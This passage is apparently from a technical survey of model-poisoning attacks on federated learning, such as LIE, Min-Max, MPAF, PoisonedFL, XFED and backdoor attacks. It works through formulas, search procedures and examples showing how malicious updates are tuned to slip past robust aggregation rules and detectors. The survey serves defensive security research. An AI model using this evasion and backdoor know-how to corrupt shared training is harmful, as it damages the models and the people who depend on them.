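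Mozaffari and colleagues also study a hybrid attacker, who compromises a handful of real clients and controls many fake ones. The attacker trains an image generator on the real clients' data and gives the fake clients synthetic examples from it. The fake clients can then compute updates that plausibly resemble honest ones, and the attacker uses these to estimate the average and spread of the honest updates.

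The cost comparison assumes that the attacker can buy control of a hijacked device for $1 and that one device in a hundred runs the target application. The attacker must then buy control of 10,000 devices for $10,000 to get 100 compromised clients, while 100 fake clients cost $100. A hybrid attacker with three compromised clients and 97 fake ones pays $300. These figures depend heavily on the one-in-a-hundred assumption, since compromised clients would cost no more than fake ones if every hijacked device ran the application.

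The experiments used CIFAR-10, divided unevenly among 1,000 clients, with 25 selected in each round. The table gives the attack impact, in percentage points, when the attacker controls about 10% of all clients.

| Server's rule | Fake only ($112) | Hybrid, 1 compromised ($111) | Hybrid, 5 compromised ($500) | Compromised only ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 27.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.0 |
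| Trimmed mean | 39.8 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.3 | 35.2 | 47.8 | 49.3 |
| Norm clipping (threshold 0.5) | 26.3 | 29.4 | 34.1 | 37.1 |

The hybrid attacker with five compromised clients did nearly as much damage as an attacker with 100, at a twentieth of the cost. One compromised client was often enough, even though its data lacked three of the ten classes and included only one picture of an aeroplane. The effect varies in size between datasets, however. On FEMNIST with median aggregation, 10% fake clients lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, and a hybrid attack with four compromised clients lowered it by 4.7.

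This comparison varies both the attacker's access to genuine data and its use of the server's aggregation rule. The fake-only attacker uses MPAF, which does not use the rule, while the hybrid and compromised attackers use an attack tailored to it. The jump from 1.3 to 35.2 points against Multi-Krum therefore cannot be attributed to genuine data alone. A fairer test would give all the attackers the same knowledge of the rule.

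One of the additional experiments comes closer to isolating the value of data. Mozaffari and colleagues kept the tailored attack, the five compromised clients and the 106 fake ones, but gave the fake clients copies of the stolen data instead of synthetic examples. The attack's impact against Multi-Krum fell from 47.8 points to 6.5. Against the median it fell to 11.0, well below the 27.0 that MPAF achieved without knowing the rule. They explain that copied data produces updates too similar for the attack to have much room to find a damaging one. The agr-only attacker in the ten-client example has the same problem with Krum, since it can't tell from its two identical values how far it can safely go.

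### Collusion and access to the global model

Collusion can mean sharing data, sharing honest updates to improve an estimate, or agreeing on what to send. Agreeing on identical updates is especially useful against Krum. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum scores each update by its distance to the 78 nearest others. If all 20 malicious clients send the same vector, each has 19 neighbours at distance zero. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr make the malicious updates identical for this reason.

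Mouri and colleagues consider this kind of coordination impractical. In a system with a million participants, the attacker would need to keep about 200,000 devices in contact, probably through a central command server. Firewalls might detect the traffic, phones join and leave unpredictably, and losing the command server could end the attack. XFED's compromised devices therefore never communicate with one another. The malware gives them all the same goal and method in advance.

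An attacker working alone can calculate less. One of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's three perturbation directions depends on how much each parameter varies between honest updates. XFED cannot use that direction because a single device has only one honest update. It also cannot directly measure the spread of honest updates, so it uses the changes between successive global models to estimate a safe distance.

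Avoiding coordination does not reduce the number of devices that the attacker must infect. In XFED's main experiments, 20% of clients are still malicious. Mouri and colleagues cite malware such as Triada, Joker and Stuxnet as evidence that hidden attacks on many devices are possible. Those cases show that malware can tamper with devices unnoticed, but not that it could reach a fifth of one application's users and alter their training code. Most of the experiments use the cross-silo setting, in which the attacker would have to breach several secure organisations. Mouri and colleagues themselves say this would be extremely difficult, an objection that applies to XFED as much as to attacks in which clients collude.

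They also tested a cross-device system with 50,000 clients, 500 of which take part in each round. At the default share, 10,000 clients would be malicious, and about 100 of them would be selected each round. If the server sends the global model only to the selected clients, each device receives it about once every 100 rounds. A device working alone would then rarely see two successive models, although XFED's calculation uses the whole sequence. The attack would need a server that sends every model to every client, or it would have to use models many rounds apart.

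Colluding attackers avoid this difficulty by sharing the models they receive. Xie and colleagues' default setting has 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and the server selects 10% of all clients in each round. Each new model goes to about 24 fake clients, all controlled by one attacker. An attack that needs "only the global models" can therefore depend on collusion, on controlling a large share of clients or on how the server distributes its models.

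Access to the model may also give the attacker feedback. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) describes a backdoor attack called CHAMP. The attacker tests each new global model to judge whether the server accepted its last update, then makes its next update more or less conspicuous in response. The attacker sees neither the aggregation rule nor other clients' updates, but it controls one of the ten clients, and that client takes part in every round. At the participation rates in *Back to the Drawing Board*, the attacker would have to wait many rounds between tests.

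### Published attacks compared

The two remaining attacks in the table below date from 2026. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a targeted data-poisoning attack on systems that inspect industrial images. The attack generates images that look like one class but carry the label of another. *StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) studies an attacker that poisons only some of the time to avoid detection. The attacker reverses its clients' gradients to varying degrees and uses the resulting global models to infer how much weight the server gives those clients.

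The shares are those each paper assumes or tests, with two exceptions. The MPAF shares come from Mozaffari and colleagues' experiments, and the LIE figure comes from the summary of the attack literature in *Back to the Drawing Board*. "Own clients" means the attacker knows only the honest updates it can compute on clients it controls.

| Attack and source | Knows the rule | Benign updates | Client type | Collusion | Attacker share |
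|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | yes, or guesses it | all, or own clients | compromised | yes | about 20% |
| LIE | no | accounts differ | compromised | yes | up to 25% |
| Min-Max, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | no | all, or own clients | compromised | yes | 20% |
| Model poisoning, Shejwalkar and colleagues | yes | own clients | compromised | yes | 0.01% as realistic; higher shares also tested |
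| MPAF, Cao and Gong | no | none | fake | one controller | 5–30% |
| PoisonedFL, Xie and colleagues | no | none; estimated from global models | fake | one controller | 17% (240 of 1,440) |
| Hybrid, Mozaffari and colleagues | yes | estimated from synthetic data | a few compromised, many fake | yes | 5–30% |
| XFED, Mouri and colleagues | no | own device only | compromised | no | 20% |
| CHAMP, McGaughey and colleagues | no | own clients | compromised | allowed, but only one attacker tested | 10% |
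| PoiCGAN, Liu and colleagues | yes, but does not use it | own clients | compromised | shared goal; no exchange described | 40% |
| Intermittent attack, Twarakavi and Nadendla | form assumed; weights inferred | own clients | compromised | yes, all act alike | 10–90% |

The shares in the last column aren't always directly comparable, because papers calculate them differently. Xie and colleagues' default of 20% is the number of fake clients divided by the number of genuine ones, so fake clients make up 17% of the total. Mozaffari and colleagues divide by the total, so their 20% setting is a stronger attack.

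"AGR-agnostic" means only that the attacker does not know the aggregation rule. Min-Max does not need to know the rule, but in its usual form 20% of the clients collude and send identical updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr call their agnostic adversary the weakest possible in federated learning, yet it has genuine data from all the colluding clients and can combine it. PoisonedFL's attacker has no genuine data, and XFED's devices cannot combine theirs, so both attackers are weaker in ways the two-by-two classification does not record.

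Conversely, an attacker who knows the rule may be weak in other ways. The model poisoner in *Back to the Drawing Board* knows the rule and its parameters but controls only one client in ten thousand. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the server's defences, on the principle that security should not depend on secrecy, but their method for generating poisoned images never uses that knowledge. The demanding assumption in their experiments is that the attacker controls eight of the 20 clients.

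The entries for CHAMP and the intermittent attack also show that an attacker described as having "no knowledge of the rule" can still get some help from the experimenter. For each defence, McGaughey and colleagues report CHAMP's result with whichever of three distance measures worked best. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 89% of the time with one measure and less than 2% of the time with another. An attacker who did not know the rule would have to choose a measure in advance or discover the right one during training. Twarakavi and Nadendla's attacker does not know the weights that the server gives to clients but assumes that the server computes a weighted average. A server that takes the median of each parameter would have no such weights to infer.

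## Attacks built for a known rule

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can simulate it before sending anything. The attacker runs the rule on honest updates, real or estimated, together with candidate malicious ones, and adjusts the candidates until the output is as harmful as possible. The methods below differ in how they define "harmful" and search for the best candidate.

### Pushing the model backwards

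Fang and colleagues try to push each parameter opposite to the direction it would move in honest training. Their objective, *s* · (*g* − *g*′), sums over all parameters how far the attack shifts the rule's output in that opposite direction. If a parameter would have risen by 1.0 but rises by only 0.95 under attack, it contributes 0.05. If it rises by more than 1.0, its contribution is negative.

They also tested an objective that ignores direction and maximises the total size of the change. With logistic regression on MNIST, this undirected attack left the error rate at 10% under trimmed mean and 12% under the median, no worse than without an attack. The directed attack raised it to 52% and 29%. Both worked against Krum, with error rates of 87% for the undirected attack and 80% for the directed one. The undirected attack probably works against Krum because it subtracts the same amount from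 every parameter in every round, so its effects accumulate. Against trimmed mean, it moves each parameter in whichever direction gives the larger change. That direction may differ from round to round, so the changes can cancel out.

Maximising the directed objective exactly is hard for Krum, because its output jumps from one client's update to another's and the attacker has to choose every parameter of every malicious update. Fang and colleagues simplify the problem by considering only updates of the form −λ*s*, which move every parameter backwards from the current global model by the same amount λ. They also assume during the calculation that all malicious clients send the same update, because the copies lower one another's Krum scores. The attacker then only has to find the largest λ at which Krum still selects the malicious update. It varies the copies slightly before sending them, since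 exact duplicates would be easy to detect.

Krum's scoring formula puts a ceiling on λ. With *n* clients, *f* of them malicious, and a model of *d* parameters, Fang and colleagues prove that

λ ≤ √(*K* / ((*n* − 2*f* − 1)*d*)) + *R*/√*d*

Here *K* is the smallest sum of squared distances from any honest model to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest honest neighbours, and *R* is the largest distance between an honest model and the current global model. The attacker can go further when the honest models are more scattered or have moved farther from the current global model in the round.

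An attacker who cannot see the honest clients' updates runs Krum on a smaller set, containing the updates its own clients would have sent honestly and one malicious candidate. If Krum rejects the candidate at every λ down to 0.00001, the attacker adds copies of it one at a time, retrying after each, until Krum selects one.

Attacking trimmed mean or the median needs no such search, because any value beyond the most extreme honest one in the harmful direction works equally well. Fang and colleagues still keep their values fairly close to that extreme to avoid attracting attention. If they are pushing the value down and the lowest honest value is 0.8, they draw values between 0.4 and 0.8. When they have to estimate the honest range, they draw values three to four standard deviations from the estimated mean.

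### The honest average plus a scaled push

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use one template for every rule. The malicious update is

malicious update = honest average + γ × *p*

where *p* is a perturbation direction and γ is the scaling factor. The general aim is to choose γ so that the server's output lands as far as possible from the honest average. *p* stays fixed during this search because robust rules generally involve sorting or selecting updates and are not differentiable, so the attacker cannot easily use gradient descent to find the best direction. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* had already used a simpler form of this template, in which an omniscient attacker changes a single parameter of the honest average by as much as the rule will accept.

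Shejwalkar and Houmansadr try three directions. The first is opposite to the honest average. The second uses only the signs of the average, so every parameter moves backwards by the same amount, as in Fang and colleagues' attack. The third lowers each parameter in proportion to its standard deviation across the honest updates, regardless of which way honest training is moving it. They reason that a large change is less conspicuous where honest clients already disagree.

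Tailoring the attack means replacing the general aim with a condition that suits the rule:

- For Krum, the attacker wants the largest γ at which Krum still selects a malicious update. Krum's output is then the malicious update itself.
- For Multi-Krum, it wants the largest γ at which all the malicious updates enter the selected set. Each one that gets in takes a place that an honest update could have had, so the attack also reduces the honest share of the average.
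- For trimmed mean and the median, no update has to be selected as a whole. The attacker looks directly for the γ that moves the output furthest.

The attack on Bulyan reuses the condition for Multi-Krum because Bulyan first selects updates in the same way. It does not separately account for Bulyan's second stage, which trims individual parameters. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr expect malicious values to survive that stage if they resemble the honest ones.

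The attacker also uses the known rule to choose *p*, by first testing each direction in a small simulation. For a system of 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the simulation uses 20 honest clients and 4 malicious ones. The direction that did best in the simulations also did best in the full-sized experiments. The attacker compares directions by the accuracy of the trained models, but chooses γ based only on the current round.

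Yang and colleagues adapt the template to backdoor attacks by reversing it. They start from an update that contains the backdoor and mix in just enough of the honest average to get it accepted. One of their targets is FLAME, a defence that shortens any update longer than the median length and then discards updates that point in unusual directions. The attacker shortens the backdoored update, then rotates it towards the honest average until its angle to any honest update is no larger than the largest angle between any two honest updates.

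That condition is a stand-in for FLAME's filter, which uses a clustering algorithm that the attack never runs. Yang and colleagues' tailored attack on MDAM, a rule that averages the most tightly grouped set of clients, also uses a stand-in, which requires the malicious update to be no further from the honest ones in that set than the largest distance between any two honest updates. Their AGR-agnostic attack uses almost the same test. A "tailored" attack can therefore make limited use of the rule, and when an experiment finds little difference between tailored and agnostic attacks, the reason may be that their calculations are very similar.

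Knowing the rule can also help an attacker who poisons data and cannot scale updates directly. Shejwalkar and colleagues vary how much mislabelled data each malicious client trains on, because more of it produces a longer and more harmful update. Against plain averaging on CIFAR-10, they use 50,000 examples per malicious client, although an ordinary client has about 50. Multi-Krum would reject such a long update, so an effective attack against it uses close to the amount of data an ordinary client has.

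### Searching for the scaling factor

To attack Krum, Fang and colleagues set λ to its theoretical upper bound and run Krum on the resulting updates. If Krum does not select the malicious update, they halve λ and try again until it does. If every value up to some limit works, this search can stop at a value only slightly above half that limit.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attacker keeps searching after the first success. It starts with a large γ, lowers it until the condition holds, then raises it until the condition fails, and so on, halving the step each time. The search ends when the change in γ falls below a small tolerance. For each test, the attacker runs the rule, or the stand-in condition, once on its own computer, and the server receives only the final update. Yang and colleagues use a similar search and report that four or five tests were enough in their experiments.

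The ten-client example shows the difference. The eight honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and the two malicious clients both send 1 − γ. Suppose the server runs Krum and the search starts at γ = 1:

| γ | Both malicious clients send | Does Krum select it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | no |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | no |
| 0.0625 | 0.9375 | yes: the halving search stops here |
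| 0.09375 | 0.90625 | yes |
| 0.109375 | 0.890625 | no |

The longer search converges to γ = 0.1, where Krum returns 0.9. With halving alone, Krum returns 0.9375, so the extra tests increase the shift from 0.0625 to 0.1.

This comparison starts both searches from the honest average, which is how Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Fang and colleagues' attack. The original attack starts from the current global model, which corresponds to an update of zero. It would fail in this example because every candidate would be negative, and so at least 0.8 from the nearest honest value. It succeeds on real models, where honest updates can vary widely relative to their average. Fang and colleagues also tried starting from the model that Krum would have selected without an attack, but found this less effective. An experiment that starts their attack from the honest average may therefore understate its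 strength.

The search in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's pseudocode can never go below half the starting γ, because the first step is a quarter of that value and each later step is half the one before. From γ = 1, it would never reach the answer of 0.1. Anyone reimplementing the search can fix this by making the first step half the starting value, as in the table.

The search also requires that if one value of γ is too large, all larger values are too. That works for a yes-or-no condition such as selection by Krum, but trimmed mean has no such condition, and its output just moves by a larger or smaller amount. In their later paper, Shejwalkar and colleagues try values of γ across a fixed range and keep the one that moves the output furthest, which they found was enough to produce strong attacks.

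### How far to go under each rule

Suppose the two malicious clients both send −100. The ten values then add up to −192, so the mean falls from 1.0 to −19.2. Trimmed mean and the median fall only to 0.95. Krum excludes the malicious values and returns 1.0, as does the newer form of Multi-Krum with *m* = 8.

An attacker who knows the rule can do better against Krum and Multi-Krum by sending less extreme values. The table gives the best result two malicious clients can get when they send the same value and know all the honest values.

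| Server's rule | Output if both send −100 | Best value to send | Output at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −19.2 | as low as possible | no lower limit |
| Trimmed mean (two removed at each end) | 0.95 | 0.8 or anything lower | 0.95 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.9 or anything lower | 0.95 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Multi-Krum (eight averaged) | 1.0 | about 0.792 | about 0.91 |

Against the mean, lowering both malicious values by 1 always lowers the output by another 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to limit how low they go. The trimmed mean and the median respond only to the order of the extreme values, not their size, so an attacker who knows the rule can stay just below 0.8 and be less conspicuous without weakening the attack.

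Malicious values that are too extreme weaken the attack against the other two rules. With Multi-Krum, both malicious values enter the average at 0.792, but at 0.7 only one does, and the output rises to about 0.94. Krum allows slightly more extreme values. Two values of 0.8 still lead it to select an honest 0.9, which is just as harmful as selecting a malicious 0.9, but at 0.7 it returns 1.0. An attacker who knows the rule can therefore work out how far to go and when going further would be useless or would weaken the attack.

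Sending identical values is only a rule of thumb, even against Krum. If one malicious client sends 0.885 and the other sends 0.75, Krum selects 0.885, which is lower than any result two identical values can produce. The value at 0.75 is close enough to 0.885 to keep its score low, but adds more to the scores of the honest values above it than a second 0.885 would. The improvement is small, but the standard tailored attack on Krum is therefore not always the strongest, even with one parameter and complete information.

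### What these attacks leave unoptimised

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations for Krum are suboptimal, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr leave the search for the best direction to future work. The damage either attack does in an experiment is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker with the same knowledge could do.

Shejwalkar and colleagues later replaced the fixed direction, which restricts the attack, with projected gradient ascent. The attacker trains the global model to increase its error on honest data and uses the resulting change to the model as the direction. The attacker scales this change to the typical length of an honest update, then runs the known rule to find the most damaging multiple. This last step is trivial for some rules. Against plain averaging, the attacker multiplies by a huge number such as 10²⁰, and against norm clipping, the attacker scales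 the update to exactly the threshold length.

The direction in this attack depends on the model and the data, but the rule still affects only the scaling. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) studies systems in which clients add random noise to their updates for privacy. Its attack chooses direction and scaling in a single calculation, maximising the global model's error with the rule's requirements as constraints, so the rule can also influence the direction.

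A second weakness is that moving the server's output a long way may not damage the model. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attacked Krum on MNIST with γ tuned to Krum, pushing directly against the honest average raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while using only the signs of the average lowered it by 24.1.

The attacks on trimmed mean support the same conclusion. When the attacker knows all the honest updates, Fang and colleagues' attack is optimal in a single round by their own measure. Yet Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by about three times as much. The extra damage must come from something the measure leaves out, such as how a change affects the model's error or how changes build up over many rounds.

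The ten-client example suggests why the size of the shift can be misleading. When the attack lowers the trimmed mean from 1.0 to 0.95, the parameter still moves in the honest direction, but 5% more slowly. If every honest value were 0.98 lower, the honest values would average 0.02 with the same spread. The same attack would again shift the output by 0.05, from 0.02 to −0.03, and the parameter would move in the wrong direction.

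Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, attack Krum and the median by trying to make the inner product of the server's output and the true gradient negative, which means that the two point more than 90 degrees apart. A small enough training step then increases the model's error instead of reducing it. The attack does not have to move the output far if the honest clients' average gradient is small compared with the variation between clients.

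The remaining restriction is that these attacks choose γ or λ afresh in each round, without considering the effect on later rounds. *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2024) calls such objectives "myopic". A larger shift now might leave the model in a state from which it recovers quickly, while a smaller one might make later attacks more effective. Li, Sun and Zheng address this with reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error which sequences of actions work best. Their attacker builds a simulator of the federated system and practises on it to learn how to attack over many rounds. If the server uses a robust rule, an accurate simulator has to include it, so the attacker uses its knowledge of the rule in every simulated round.

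## Attacks built without knowing the rule

An attacker who cannot simulate the aggregation rule needs another way to decide how far a malicious update can deviate from honest ones. Some attacks measure the spread of the honest updates and keep the malicious update within it. Others use past changes in the global model or its response to the attack. All of them rely on an assumption about the server's defense, and each is less effective against a rule that does not fit that assumption.

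### A small shift in every parameter

LIE limits the size of its changes according to how much honest clients ordinarily differ. Earlier defences looked for large changes, and Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) argued in *A Little Is Enough* that small changes to many parameters would get past them. For each parameter, the attacker computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the honest values, estimating both from its own clients if it cannot see the rest. Every malicious client then sends μ + zσ, with the same z for every parameter.

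The value of z comes from an argument about the median. Of *n* clients, *f* are malicious and a majority is ⌊*n*/2 + 1⌋. The malicious value becomes the median if *s* = ⌊*n*/2 + 1⌋ − *f* honest clients lie further out than it does. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, a majority is 26, so *s* is 16.

Baruch and colleagues take the largest z for which Φ(z) is below (*n* − *s*)/*n*, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution lying below μ + zσ. This gives 34/50 = 0.68 and a z of about 0.47. But only the 40 honest clients can lie beyond the malicious value, and at that z about 13 of them do, three fewer than required. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) instead uses (*n* − *f* − *s*)/(*n* − *f*), which gives 24/40 = 0.6 and a z of about 0.25. This puts 16 honest clients beyond the malicious value on average. Even then, fewer than 16 will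 lie beyond it for roughly half of the parameters, so the attack captures the median less reliably than the original argument implies.

The original experiments used shifts much larger than the maximum from either formula. On CIFAR-10, a fifth of the 51 workers were malicious and moved every parameter by one standard deviation, while the corrected formula gives a maximum of about 0.28. Accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. These must be proportions of the original accuracy, because the model reached only 59.6% without an attack and could not have lost 66 percentage points.

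Krum did worst because an honest update is close to the average in most parameters but far from it in some. Suppose a model has *d* parameters that vary independently, each with standard deviation σ. Two honest updates are about √(2*d*) · σ apart, while a LIE update is about √((1 + z²)*d*) · σ from each honest one. Whenever z is below 1, the malicious update is nearer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum tends to select it. This can happen with a single malicious client. Even with only 5% of clients malicious, accuracy under Krum fell by a third.

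Plain averaging did best against LIE because it dilutes the shift. If 24% of clients move a parameter by 1.5σ, the mean moves by only 0.36σ. LIE relies on the server discarding honest updates in favour of malicious ones, but plain averaging includes every update.

The backdoor version of LIE shows the same pattern. The attacker trains a model on images with a trigger, penalises it for leaving the range μ ± zσ, and then clips every parameter to that range. With z set to 0.2 on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 80.7% of images under trimmed mean, 84.3% under Bulyan and 95.1% under Krum, but on only 7.3% under averaging. Averaging lost this advantage in a test on MNIST with z raised to 1 and more weight on the backdoor, where the trigger always worked.

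LIE also needs honest updates to differ enough from one another. The conference version of *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch et al., 2019) states this condition and reports that even MNIST meets it. One NeurIPS referee asked whether it was a tautology to show that defences fail outside their working hypothesis. The objection has some force if the paper is read as a criticism of the defences' proofs, but ordinary training data can violate the hypothesis, which matters to someone running a server.

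A server can reduce the variation by asking clients to send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients. If each new gradient gets a weight of 0.1 and its noise is independent from round to round, the random part of a client's update shrinks to about 23% of its former size, and LIE's permitted shift shrinks with it.

### Staying among the honest updates

Min-Max and Min-Sum measure distances between whole updates instead of counting clients. Both add γ × *p* to the honest average, as in the template described earlier, and look for the largest γ that satisfies a constraint. The honest updates the attacker can see or estimate are *x*₁, …, *x*ₕ, and the malicious update is *y*. Min-Max requires the distance from *y* to each *x*ᵢ to be no greater than the largest distance between any two honest updates. For Min-Sum, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr require the sum of squared distances from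 *y* to all the honest updates to be no greater than the largest such sum for any honest update.

They use the same iterative search for γ in both attacks, but Min-Sum has an exact solution. Let μ be the average of the *h* honest updates. For any point *y*, the sum of squared distances to them is

Σ‖*y* − *x*ⱼ‖² = *h*‖*y* − μ‖² + Σ‖*x*ⱼ − μ‖²

The last term does not depend on *y*, so it cancels when the attacker compares the malicious update with an honest one. What remains is

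‖*y* − μ‖ ≤ maxᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − μ‖

The malicious update may therefore lie in any direction from the honest average, as far away as the farthest honest update. The attacker can compute γ directly by dividing that distance by the length of *p*.

Min-Sum does not always keep the malicious update closer to the average than Min-Max does, although Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say that it does and describe its constraint as the stricter one. Suppose seven honest clients send 1 and one sends 2, making the average 1.125, and the attacker wants to push the value down. Under Min-Max, the malicious value must stay within 1 of every honest value, including the 2, so it can go no lower than 1. Under Min-Sum, it can be as far from the average as the 2 is, which is 0.875, so it can go down to 0.25.

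Min-Max can also allow the larger shift. If two honest updates lie one unit either side of their average in one parameter and the attacker changes a different parameter, Min-Max allows a shift of about 1.73 and Min-Sum a shift of 1. Min-Sum can allow the larger shift when one unusual client lies on the side away from the attack. However, a larger shift does not guarantee more damage. In the example with seven 1s and a 2, if two malicious clients join, trimmed mean and the median both return 1.0 whichever of the two attacks the clients use.

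In large models the two limits may be close together. If the parameters vary independently with the same σ, both limits allow a displacement of about √*d* · σ. LIE would move that far with z = 1, but moves only a quarter as far with z = 0.25. This helps explain why LIE looks weaker in later comparisons than in the original experiments. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's CIFAR-10 tests where the attacker knew neither the aggregation rule nor the honest updates, LIE lowered accuracy by 30.0 points, while their own agnostic attacks lowered it by up to 44.5.

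Both attacks are designed for a server that looks for updates too far from the others. DnC instead looks for unusual updates along the direction of greatest variation. This exposes the malicious updates, which all depart from the average in the same direction, while honest updates scatter in many. In the idealised model with 10,000 parameters, the honest updates spread by about σ along that direction and the malicious ones sit about 100σ away, even though their total distance from the average is ordinary. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the largest drop in accuracy under DnC was 6.1 points, caused by an attack tailored to DnC.

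Under plain averaging, which has no filter to avoid, how much damage an attacker gives up by being cautious seems to depend on the setting. Min-Max did comparatively little damage in the MNIST experiment by Mouri and colleagues described earlier, but Xie and colleagues report an error rate of 97.9% for the same attack on MNIST. Xie and colleagues divided the data unevenly between clients, which widens the gaps between honest updates and lets Min-Max send malicious updates that are further from the honest ones.

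### The ten clients again

In the ten-client example, Min-Max allows the malicious clients to send 0.8. Min-Sum gives the same limit, because the farthest honest value lies 0.2 from the average of 1.0.

LIE can have little effect with so few clients. A majority is six, so four honest clients must have updates farther from the mean than those of the two malicious clients. Four is half of the eight honest clients, so the corrected formula gives a z of zero and the attack does nothing. The original formula gives a z of about 0.25, and both malicious clients send 0.97.

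Baruch and colleagues also suggest that an attacker who thinks the server may simply take the mean have one malicious client attack the mean while the rest use the cautious attack. The last column of the table shows this mixture, with one malicious client sending −1,000,000 and the other sending Min-Max's value, 0.8.

| Server's rule | LIE: both send 0.97 | Min-Max or Min-Sum: both send 0.8 | Mixture |
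|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.99 | 0.96 | about −100,000 |
| Trimmed mean (two removed at each end) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Median | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Krum | 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.9 or 1.0 (tied scores) |
| Multi-Krum (eight averaged) | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

With two values of 0.8, the attackers do as well against trimmed mean and the median, and almost exactly as well against Krum and Multi-Krum, as they could by sending identical values chosen for the rule. Not knowing the rule weakens the attack only against the mean. The mixture removes that disadvantage, but it has less effect on Multi-Krum and possibly none on Krum, because the extreme client no longer helps the other one look typical. It also makes one attacker easy to spot.

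### Pushing the same way for many rounds

A shift that looks harmless in one round can ruin a model if it recurs in the same direction. Özfatura and colleagues measured how closely LIE's perturbations on CIFAR-10 aligned from one round to the next. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.94 without momentum and 0.995 when clients gave their previous momentum a weight of 0.9. It is high because the attacker adds a multiple of the standard deviations, which are always positive and change slowly.

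They then reversed the sign of LIE's perturbation in every other round and tested it against trimmed mean. The model trained normally. The individual shifts were as large as before, so most of LIE's strength must come from their accumulation across rounds. Momentum therefore leaves less variation to conceal LIE's perturbations, but it also makes successive perturbations point in more similar directions.

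Özfatura and colleagues' attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP), builds on this. Each malicious update starts from a point between the server's previous aggregate and the current honest average, and moves roughly at right angles to the direction of training. They describe the attacker as not knowing the aggregation rule, but they designed ROP around Centered Clipping. That rule shortens updates that are too far from a reference point, the previous aggregate, so an attack that starts near it can avoid being shortened. Their proposed defence processes clients in groups and moves the reference point after each group so that the attacker cannot predict it.

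Attackers with no honest updates have to rely even more on the global model. In MPAF, each fake client sends a large multiple of the difference between a randomly chosen model and the current global model. This works when the rule admits part of an extreme update or lets it bias the result. Xie and colleagues found that MPAF raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 35% to 90% under norm clipping and to 68% under trimmed mean. The error rate stayed at 35% under Multi-Krum, which discards distant updates entirely.

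MPAF's malicious updates also partly cancel out. In a test on MNIST with trimmed mean, more than 35% of their parameters changed sign from each round to the next. Fang and colleagues' attack began with about 10% changing sign and a high error rate, but the share later passed 40% and the model recovered. Xie and colleagues conclude that existing attacks cancel themselves out. This does not explain LIE's weakness well, because its perturbation keeps its direction. LIE still raised the error rate in that setting by less than one point, which suggests that its steps are too small.

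PoisonedFL, Xie and colleagues' own attack, fixes the direction before training begins:

1. The attacker draws a random sign for each parameter and uses the same signs in every round. A plus means that the malicious updates always push the parameter up, and a minus that they always push it down.
2. To make the relative sizes of the pushes look natural, the attacker estimates the honest contribution to the last change in the global model. It rescales its own previous update to the length of that change, subtracts it and keeps only the sizes of what remains.
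3. It sets the length of the new update to *c* times the length of the last global change, starting with *c* = 8.
4. It checks whether the global model has moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If the evidence is too weak, it multiplies *c* by 0.7, but never goes below 0.5.

The check in the last step is a statistical test. If the server were filtering out every malicious update, the number of parameters that moved in the attacker's chosen direction would follow a binomial distribution with probability one half, because the attacker drew the signs at random. The attacker treats the attack as successful if a number at least as high as the one observed would arise by chance at most 1% of the time. In a model with a million parameters, this requires about 50.12% of them to match. The test can therefore detect a very slight influence, but passing it does not show that the attack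 has harmed the model.

Xie and colleagues rely on the observation that moving a trained model far enough in almost any random direction destroys its accuracy, so their attack does not need an accurate estimate of the honest direction. In their experiments, more than 90% of the parameters ended up moving in the direction of their chosen signs. At the default number of fake clients, the attack reduced the model to random guessing or worse in 29 of 45 combinations of dataset and rule. Its weakest result was on the Purchase dataset under FLAME, where the error rate rose from 12% to 28%.

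PoisonedFL relies on servers not treating a steady update direction as suspicious. FLDetector is poorly suited to catching it because it looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time. A server could look for clients whose update signs hardly change, since honest updates vary more. Xie and colleagues built such a detector, then evaded it by flipping a small random portion of the signs in each round, which slightly weakened the attack. This evasion requires the attacker to anticipate the detector.

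### Setting the scale without collusion

Each compromised client in XFED works alone and uses past changes in the global model as a substitute for the spread of honest updates. Mouri and colleagues expect these changes to become similar in size to the distances between honest models as training converges.

For each parameter, the client takes the median of all past changes and adds λ times their median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a change from that median. The experiments use λ = 4. The length of the resulting vector, μ, is the distance between the malicious update and the honest one. The stronger version of the attack, X_uv, shifts the update in the direction opposite to the client's own honest update.

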